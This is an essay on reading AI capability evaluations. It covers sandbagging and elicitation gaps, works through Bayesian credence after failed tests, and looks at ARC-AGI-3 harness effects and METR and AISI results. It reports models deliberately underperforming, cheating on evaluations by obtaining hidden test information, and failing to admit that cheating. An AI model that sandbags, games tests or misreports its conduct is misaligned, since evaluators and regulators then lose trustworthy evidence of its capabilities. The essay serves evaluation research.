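# Hidden AI capabilities, sandbagging and the view that stakes should not change credence

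## What a failed capability test is evidence of

Developers of large AI models, government institutes and independent testers examine new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone develop a new pathogen. Governments rely on the results, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as key components of AI governance because they give regulators evidence about what a system can do and where to intervene. When a model passes such a test, the result is fairly easy to interpret. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

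The interpretation of a failed test bears on an older dispute in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, about whether the consequences of being wrong can change what a person ought to believe. Many people feel that a possible catastrophe calls for more suspicion than a possible nuisance. Others reply that suspicion should depend on the evidence, however harmful an error would be.

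A model attempts fifty open-ended tasks, each of which requires it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack, and it fails all fifty. This is a null result, meaning the model did not show the capability the testers were looking for. How confident should the testers now be that it has the capability anyway?

### Confidence, evidence and stakes

A credence is a degree of confidence, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that the model can write working attacks would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, this reading of probability as a fair betting ratio underlies Bayesian confirmation theory, today's most popular account of how evidence supports hypotheses.

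Purism is the view that only truth-relevant factors can affect how confident a person should be in a claim. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, defines a factor as truth-relevant to a claim if it raises or lowers the probability of that claim, as clouds do for the claim that it will rain today. All other factors are practical. The fact that rain would ruin a wedding does not make rain more likely, so a purist gives the wedding no weight in setting a credence about the weather, though it may still be a reason to hire a tent. The rival view, pragmatic encroachment, holds that practical factors such as the stakes can help determine what a person knows or may justifiably believe. In its credal form, it holds that they can help determine how confident a person should be.

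Only the credal form would change the answer about the fifty failures, and many encroachers do not hold it. Most of the debate that Kim surveys is about knowledge. One question is whether two travellers who hear the same remark about a train's stops can differ in what they know because only one of them urgently needs to arrive. Many of the philosophers who say yes think that high stakes can stop a given level of confidence from counting as belief, but do not change the level of confidence that the evidence justifies. They could therefore agree with a purist about how likely the model is to have the capability.

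Under this definition, stakes count as practical only if they do not affect the probability of the claim. If a high score would keep a model off the market, its developer has a motive to want a low one, which makes a rigged test somewhat more likely. A purist can count that motive as evidence about the developer's conduct, but cannot raise their credence in a hidden capability merely because it would be terrible.

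Purists set the terrible outcome aside, but they don't have to conclude from fifty failures that the model lacks the capability. That conclusion comes from the score-only reading, which treats the test result as all the evidence there is and is hard to reconcile with purism. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who worked out a theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, laid down a "Requirement of Total Evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that a scientist's degree of belief should be based on the total relevant evidence available to the scientist or the scientific community at the time. A probability based only on the score is the right credence for someone who knows nothing else relevant, but anyone who has run a capability test knows more than the score.

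Testers know how they ran the test. According to Carro and colleagues, this includes whether they reached the model through a raw programming interface or a finished assistant, what settings and auxiliary tools they used, how many queries or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) the budget allowed, and which prompting techniques they used to turn each task into an input. Any of these can change how likely a capable model is to fail, so they are truth-relevant in Kim's sense. Testers may also have transcripts, which are records of what the model wrote and did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts carry information about capability even when a test is too easy for its scores to separate strong models. In some domains, that information was in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in its messages. This finding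 concerns tests that models pass, so it is only indirect evidence about failures. Still, a tester who has transcripts of fifty failed attacks and looks only at the total is ignoring evidence.

### Performance and competence

Circumstances matter this much because what a system does on one occasion is different from what it is able to do. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965, calling the underlying capacity competence and its expression on a particular occasion performance. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, recount Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between humans and machines should respect the distinction. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate it so that it does not presuppose anything like human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour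 meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or can fail from nerves despite knowing the material.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models apply the distinction between performance and competence almost exclusively to successes. These researchers ask whether a model that got the answer right had really worked it out, but seldom ask whether a model that got it wrong could have done better. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the error of assuming that failure always indicates missing competence. This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure that are not part of the ability under test.

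Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also measured the probability the models assigned to each sentence. The direct measure often gave better results. Judging a sentence explicitly is an extra task, and a model can fail at it even when it tracks grammar well. A model can also fail because it has too little computing time. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of steps before it answers. One test sentence described someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With few steps the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and with more steps the same model settled on "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few steps would have recorded a failure. Memorised answers can also hide a capability.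 Nanda and colleagues found that a small network had already formed a general method for a type of arithmetic while answers it had memorised earlier were still spoiling its results on new problems.

Researchers can disagree about whether a model failed a test because it lacks the capability or because the test made extraneous demands. When models did worse on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool for running code. We cannot tell from the scores whether counting is an extraneous demand or part of what it takes to solve such puzzles. Explaining failures by auxiliary factors also risks making excuses for models, because with enough such factors no failure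 would count against any capability.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure is a reason to lower one's credence in a capability, but that it supports concluding the capability is absent only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the capability being present. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few chunks rather than as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

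*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one missed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, because unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that parses answers may be to blame. Fifty failures in a row are unlikely to be chance, but they may share a cause. A single bad prompt template, broken answer parser or decision by the model to hold back can spoil every item. Adding items to a test reduces the role of chance but does not rule out a common cause.

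### What it is for a model to have a capability

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the model can do, beyond what it did. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (such as prompts and sampling settings) under which the model reliably succeeds, across the relevant range of tasks, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. A model "tries" in this sense if that explanation best predicts what it will do, which doesn't require will or consciousness.

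Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural check for whether a model is attempting the task. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 plus 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first half of this check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. In their protocol, testers discard every output that fails the check and judge the model on the rest, under several different sets of conditions.

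Under the definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of conditions. Testers can therefore show that the capability is absent only by ruling out every set. The testers of the model with fifty failures have tried only a few.

The other implication concerns outputs that were not attempts at the task. Harding and Sharadin do not discuss sandbagging by name, but their argument about refusals applies to it. They argue that training on human preferences makes a model far less likely to attempt hate speech but leaves its ability to produce it largely intact. By the same reasoning, a model that writes broken attacks on purpose is not attempting to write working ones, so its failures are no more informative about its ability than refusals would be. These failures are hard to recognise. Suppose a model adds correctly and then reports the sum plus one. Its answer changes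 when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does, so it passes both halves of the behavioural check and would be recorded as an honest attempt that failed. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone does not settle whether a model is trying, and that testers may have to look inside it.

Testers also have some choice about what counts as "the model". Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability missing from a bare language model may appear once someone adds a harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks progress. It makes sense to test for danger using the model together with whatever harness a competent misuser could plausibly supply.

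### From a miss rate to a credence

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, scaffolding or training that testers use to try to bring out a system's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system showed in a test and what it can do under better elicitation. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, whether by the system itself or because its developer arranged it. A capable model can fail a test for either reason, so both weaken a failed test as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Failure counts heavily against capability if a capable model would almost certainly have passed, but much less if a capable model would have failed half the time.

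A little probability theory makes this exact. Let *p* be the prior, the credence before the test that the model has the capability, in the light of all other evidence. Let *m* be the miss rate, the probability that a model which has the capability nevertheless fails to show it. Assume that a model without the capability always fails. A null result can then come about in two ways. Either the model is capable and the test missed it, which has probability *pm*, or the model is incapable, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new credence is the share of the total that belongs to the capable case:

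credence after a null result = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The miss rate itself has two parts. Let *s* be the chance that a capable model holds back on purpose, and *e* the chance that ordinary elicitation fails on a capable model that does not hold back. Then

*m* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*

where the factor (1 − *s*) ensures that nobody counts the same failure twice.

Suppose there is a 30% prior chance that a model has the capability, a 10% chance that a capable model holds back, and a 20% chance that ordinary elicitation fails when it doesn't. These numbers are invented. A capable model would then fail the test 28% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), and a failed test would lower the credence that the model has the capability from 30% to 10.7% (0.30 × 0.28 / (0.30 × 0.28 + 0.70)).

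Suppose a thousand models are in the same position, and 300 have the capability. Thirty of those sandbag, and 54 of the other 270 fail because of poor elicitation, which makes 84 failures among capable models. All 700 incapable models fail as well. So 84 of the 784 failures, or roughly one in nine, come from capable models.

The score-only reading gives 0. The formula gives that figure only if the miss rate is set at 0, meaning that a capable model never fails the test. That is a strong empirical claim about the test, and fifty failures don't support it. Because the calculation doesn't use the stakes, a purist who rejects the 10.7% must dispute the prior, one of the two failure rates or the assumption about incapable models.

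In this example, absence of the capability is still by far the best explanation of the failures, with a probability of nearly 90%. Someone who follows the rule of Grzankowski and colleagues could reasonably infer that the model lacks it. But that conclusion leaves out how probable the other explanations remain. The developer must still decide whether a one-in-nine chance that the model has the capability is small enough to justify releasing it, and purists don't object to letting stakes govern decisions.

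Varying the two failure rates, with the prior at 30% throughout, shows how much depends on each:

| Chance of holding back (*s*) | Chance that ordinary elicitation fails (*e*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Credence after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20.5% |
| 100% | any | 100% | 30% |

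Suppose the testers respond to the 10.7% by writing better prompts, supplying better tools and allowing more computation until *e* is close to 0. The credence then falls only to about 4.1%. Repeating the test has the same limit, because a model that holds back on purpose under one prompt may do so under all of them. Three attempts with fully independent elicitation failures would cut *e* from 20% to 0.8% and the credence to 4.4%, but real attempts by one team with the same habits are not fully independent. To get below 4.1%, the testers need a method that works on models that hold back, or evidence that such models are rarer than one in ten.

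Suspicion of sandbagging can stop a null result from being reassuring, but it cannot make a plain null result a reason for greater alarm. The testers update by multiplying the prior odds by the miss rate, which takes the odds from 3 to 7 down to 0.84 to 7. Since a miss rate cannot exceed 1, the odds cannot go up. Even a tester who was certain that any capable model would sandbag would end at the prior of 30%. Anyone who is more worried after fifty plain failures than before has either made a mistake or learned something besides the fact of failure.

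That result assumes that incapable models always fail, which is reasonable for open-ended attacks on software, since nobody completes those by luck, but not for a multiple-choice exam. A model that guesses at random on twenty questions with four options each will get all twenty wrong about three times in a thousand, so a score of zero would suggest that the model could identify the correct answers and avoided them. If incapable models fail with probability *q*, the formula becomes *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*q*), and the credence rises above the prior whenever *m* is greater than *q*. A purist can accept this rise because the evidence produced it.

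Given the assumptions, the algebra is uncontroversial, but the inputs are open to dispute. With both failure rates as in the running example, a prior of 5% leaves a credence of 1.5% after the test, while a prior of 60% leaves one of 29.6%. A prior can rest partly on a model's performance in other domains, which Harding and Sharadin observe is how people typically judge a capability that has no benchmark. An estimate of *e* might come from the record of how much models improved when someone put more effort into eliciting their capabilities. The chance of holding back, *s*, looks hardest to estimate, because testers fail to notice the models that do it most successfully. If nothing constrains *s*, an evaluator who fears the capability can choose whatever value yields an alarming credence. The argument would then be Pascalian, because its conclusion would depend on the size of the possible harm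 rather than on evidence that the harm is likely. Whether purists can justify a credence well above the score-only figure therefore depends on whether evidence from real models and real tests can fix *s*, *e* and *p*, at least within usefully narrow ranges.

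## One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The chance that ordinary elicitation fails is the easiest of the three unknowns in that calculation to study, because testers can rerun the same model under better conditions and see how much its score changes. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published such a comparison for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing it. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Nobody was hiding anything, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a high score.

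ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games, and skill at them is not a dangerous capability. It is a good first case because fear of a catastrophe cannot have influenced how anyone read the two scores.

### The games and the two harnesses

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what the moves do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, a game qualified only if at least two of ten members of the public solved it completely the first time they saw it.

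The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1% for that level, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

A harness, the code around a model, also determines what information from earlier in a run the model can use when it chooses its next move, and this differed between the two runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by summarising them, which OpenAI calls compaction.

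OpenAI had worked out why this matters five weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game afresh each turn with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

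ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 points at "high". More computing doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100. Chance doesn't explain it either. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so luck affects each one, but the lowest Adapter score is 34 points above the highest Standard one.

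ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Sol's 7.8% came from that harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news outlets, including TNW, compared it with 99.9% instead. That comparison credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

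### The model or the model plus its tools

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the capability behind the 99.9% score belongs to Astra itself, rather than to Astra together with OpenAI's software, because reliable success in some set of background conditions is enough. The Adapter gives the model no information about the games. It lets Astra keep conclusions it had already reached.

ARC Prize reasonably replies that deciding what to write down is part of learning an unfamiliar game, and that a future general intelligence should be able to do it. This resembles the dispute over whether counting is an extraneous demand in letter puzzles. The two sides are measuring slightly different abilities, and each score is right for its purpose.

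Other harnesses contribute much more. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could execute its own code. Astra wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games, and ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games inside an agent system with persistent memory and a supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the same model 30.16%. NVIDIA warns that this is not a controlled comparison, since the reasoning settings and much else differed. ARC Prize has also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, so that score is not evidence about any model.

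A misuser could clearly supply the Adapter, since TNW points out that it relies on documented features any developer can call. If the test had involved break-ins instead of games, the higher score would have been the one to worry about. But this reasoning doesn't apply to every harness, as the replay harness shows. If a harness succeeds only because an expert has written the attack into it, the model has added little to what the expert could already do. The harnesses that count are those a misuser could obtain without already having the skill being tested.

 

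Harnesses also improve after a model's release, so *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a developer who claims a system cannot cause a catastrophe must show a large margin of safety.

### How large the gaps have been

Cybersecurity has some of the best-documented cases. InterCode-CTF is a set of high-school-level hacking exercises in which the player searches a deliberately vulnerable system for a hidden string, the flag. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 exercises, or 29%, and suggested that the model's hacking ability was low. That December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

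The two teams used different models, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure elicitation alone. The results Turtayev and colleagues got with one model, GPT-4o, are more informative. GPT-4o solved 30% of 85 exercises in a single attempt of ten steps, about the same share as Gemini, and 50% with ten attempts. With more tools, a fuller record of its actions and a prompt to write down a thought before each action, it solved 83%, so better elicitation of the same model closed most of the gap between the teams' scores. The team reached 95% by adding a second model for planning, more steps and repeated attempts.

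Some of these successes may have come from memorised answers. The agent occasionally submitted the flag of a different exercise, and when the team told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which suggested the exercises were easy, but the team could not rule out that the model had seen some answers in training. Memorised answers would have helped the weaker agent too, so they explain the high final score better than they explain the rise.

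Such gains can be cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found an improvement of more than 40% on the same benchmark for less than $36 of computing, which almost any attacker could afford.

A study by METR (2024), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, compared elicitation gains with the gain from one model generation to the next. METR ran agents on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, raised GPT-4's score from about 5% to about 30%. METR called this gain comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a method for choosing among candidate actions added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR for the claim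 that elicitation matters much more than model version, but METR's post supports only the claim that the two gains are comparable.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model's capabilities dramatically once it has been competently trained to act as an agent. Newer measurements make that conclusion look less secure, at least for cybersecurity. METR's agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens per task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the most capable models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to roughly 14. In a simulated network attack that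 would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### From past gaps to a credence

Suppose an evaluator reruns 20 earlier tests in which a model scored below the danger threshold, this time with better tools. In 5 of them, the score rises past the threshold. A new model then scores below the threshold. How confident should the evaluator be that it would cross the threshold if retested with better tools?

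Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple answer. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens next time at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 6/22, or about 27%. The rule assumes that every possible underlying rate was equally likely before seeing the record, and it prevents a short record from producing certainty. Even if none of the 20 scores had risen past the threshold, the rule would give 1/22, or about 4.5%.

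The numbers are invented, but the argument has the structure a purist needs. The score alone gives a credence of 0, and adding the record raises it to 27%. Neither step uses the size of the possible harm, so an evaluator would get the same 27% if the threshold concerned puzzle games.

In the record, 27% of failing models turned out to be capable. That figure is already a credence after a null result. The miss rate in the earlier formula is the share of capable models that fail a test, so the 27% cannot serve as that rate. The figure is also incomplete, since a model that holds back on purpose might do so on the rerun too.

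METR has recommended something similar, using measured gains from elicitation to make "very approximate estimates" of how a model would perform after more work. It adds that its tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the gains.

That caveat points to the main objection, which is that past gaps may be a poor set of cases from which to judge the new one. It is a strong objection. Turtayev and colleagues set out to beat an earlier result, and a team that tried the same and failed would have had less to publish. Gains also differ by task. AISI found that computing beyond the usual budget did not improve models' results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success at offensive security tasks kept rising with spending, while the strongest models were close to their best on defensive tasks within about 20 tool calls. Even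 within ARC-AGI-3, one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

However, AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing, so a record of older models may understate the gap for the next one. Poor reporting also makes it harder to tell which past tests are comparable. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

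These reasons can justify changing the correction, sometimes shrinking it a great deal, but not setting it at zero. A correction of zero assumes that the new test brought out everything the model could do, which a quarter of earlier tests failed to do. It is also a mistake to keep narrowing the class of comparable tests. With none left, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, which reflects only the assumption built into the rule, so an evaluator who wanted an alarming answer could get one by declaring every past case irrelevant. It is safer to start from the wider record and move away from 27% only as far as the comparable cases justify.

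### Failures by chance

A null result can also mislead because the testers ran too few trials. Suppose a model fails 300 independent trials of the same task. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After 50 straight failures, they could say with the same confidence only that it is below about 6%.

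This bound holds only for the harness they used. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and later 97.1% with one. Repeating the test 300 times without a harness would probably have confirmed the zero precisely, because more trials reduce sampling error but not the elicitation gap. Changing the budget or the tools might reveal the gap, though *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that even when scores stop rising, the cause may be the test's limit on turns or time.

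A success rate below 1% is not always reassuring either. By the same arithmetic, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. One success may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry and can recognise when an attempt has worked.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turns this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators first choose a safety threshold, the success rate they would consider too high, and then ask whether the observed successes and failures are enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. A threshold of 1% requires about 300 failures without a success, and a threshold of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

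Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, in which evaluators check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. A further correction accounts for testing many capabilities at once, which gives evaluators more chances to declare one absent by mistake. Under the Bonferroni correction, the simplest kind, an evaluator testing ten capabilities would need about 530 straight failures on each, instead of 300, to rule out a 1% success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had run too few trials to support their negative findings at the thresholds implied by those evaluations' own policy claims.

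## Scores that may be too high: METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Weak tools and short runs of trials make a model look less capable than it is, so the corrections so far have mostly raised credences. But scores can also be too high. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that METR produced three estimates of its ability and endorsed none of them. The highest estimate was more than twenty times the lowest.

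### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, not how long the model can run unattended.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours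 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Sol.

### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by doing something the task disallowed. In one task Sol obtained information about the hidden tests that would judge its work, and in another it got hold of code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. The estimate of Sol's horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

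| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

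Suppose a model makes 100 runs at tasks of one length. It solves 40 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the tester discards them and 60% if they count as successes, so its horizon could be shorter than that task length, equal to it or longer. The tester wants to know how many of the 20 the model would have solved if it had kept to the rules. Counting them as failures assumes it would have solved none, counting them as successes assumes all 20, and discarding them assumes half, the same share as in the honest runs.

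All of these assumptions are doubtful. A model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve, in which case discarding those runs overstates its ability. It may also cheat on tasks it could have solved, because the shortcut is quicker. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can understate the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard a run in which the model went looking for the answer, because the model was not attempting the task.

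When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. The 11.3-hour figure seems more plausible, but it is right only if METR caught all the cheating that mattered and Sol would have failed every task it cheated on if it had attempted them honestly.

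METR therefore relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Carnap's requirement of total evidence supports using other evidence when a score is uninformative, but some of this evidence came from the developer, which also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

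### Cheating in AISI's tests

Other models cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers flag-finding exercises like those in InterCode-CTF, in which the model must stay within a permitted scope. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and that all five attempted to cheat. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%.

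These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that up to 14% of the results were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it has reported. The rates are minimums, because the language model that AISI used to flag cheating may have missed some cases. Asking the models about their conduct was not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating.

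Sol had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests, but GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher one in AISI's. The gap in AISI's tests is only about seven runs, which could be chance. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply one test's cheating rate to another. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability, and thinks that the details of a model's training matter a good deal. So testers have no standard amount to subtract from a score for cheating, just as they have none to add for weak elicitation.

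### Correcting in both directions

The score-only reading is unsafe for a pass as well as for a failure. In the earlier example, 300 of the thousand models have the capability, and with a miss rate of 28%, 216 of those pass. If incapable models never pass, a pass proves the capability. But if 5% of the 700 incapable models pass by undetected cheating, there are 35 false passes, and the credence after a pass falls from 100% to 86%. If 20% of them do, it falls to 61%.

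A purist who uses known elicitation gaps to raise a credence after a model fails a test must therefore be just as ready to use evidence of cheating to lower one after a model passes, since both are evidence about how far scores can be trusted. An evaluator who makes only upward corrections is probably doing so because they lead to the more frightening answer. In that case, fear has affected the credence, even though each correction has a respectable evidential reason on its own. The direction of an evaluator's corrections over many tests is therefore better evidence of this than any single correction.

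Someone who puts Sol's horizon at 270 hours "to be safe" fails this check. It might be sensible to plan for a model that capable, but the only reason to choose 270 hours as an estimate of what Sol can do is that it is the most alarming of the three figures.

Correcting scores only upward does not prove that an evaluator is biased. The test may leave no room for cheating, or reviewers may have already dealt with the cheating runs. Upward and downward corrections also don't have to be the same size. The opposite bias is possible too. A developer eager to release a model could throw out every doubtful success and make no allowance for weak elicitation, in which case commercial stakes, rather than fear, would be distorting the credence.

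Besides cheating, errors in task lengths may make time horizons too high. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would lower Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to about 8.

Even without cheating, a model's success on tidy test tasks may also overstate what it can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are more than 30 times too long. Part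 of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times come from people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the horizons three or four times too long.

METR later broadened its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

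How far these results should lower a credence depends on the claim. They matter a great deal for whether a model could automate AI research, which involves choosing what to work on. They matter less for whether it can write a working attack on a piece of software, because an attack either works or doesn't, which makes it more like the tasks in METR's original set.

### What a success proves

People who correct scores mostly upward can reasonably reply that a genuine success proves a model has an ability, but a model may fail at tasks it is able to do. An evaluator can therefore treat scores as minimums without being swayed by fear.

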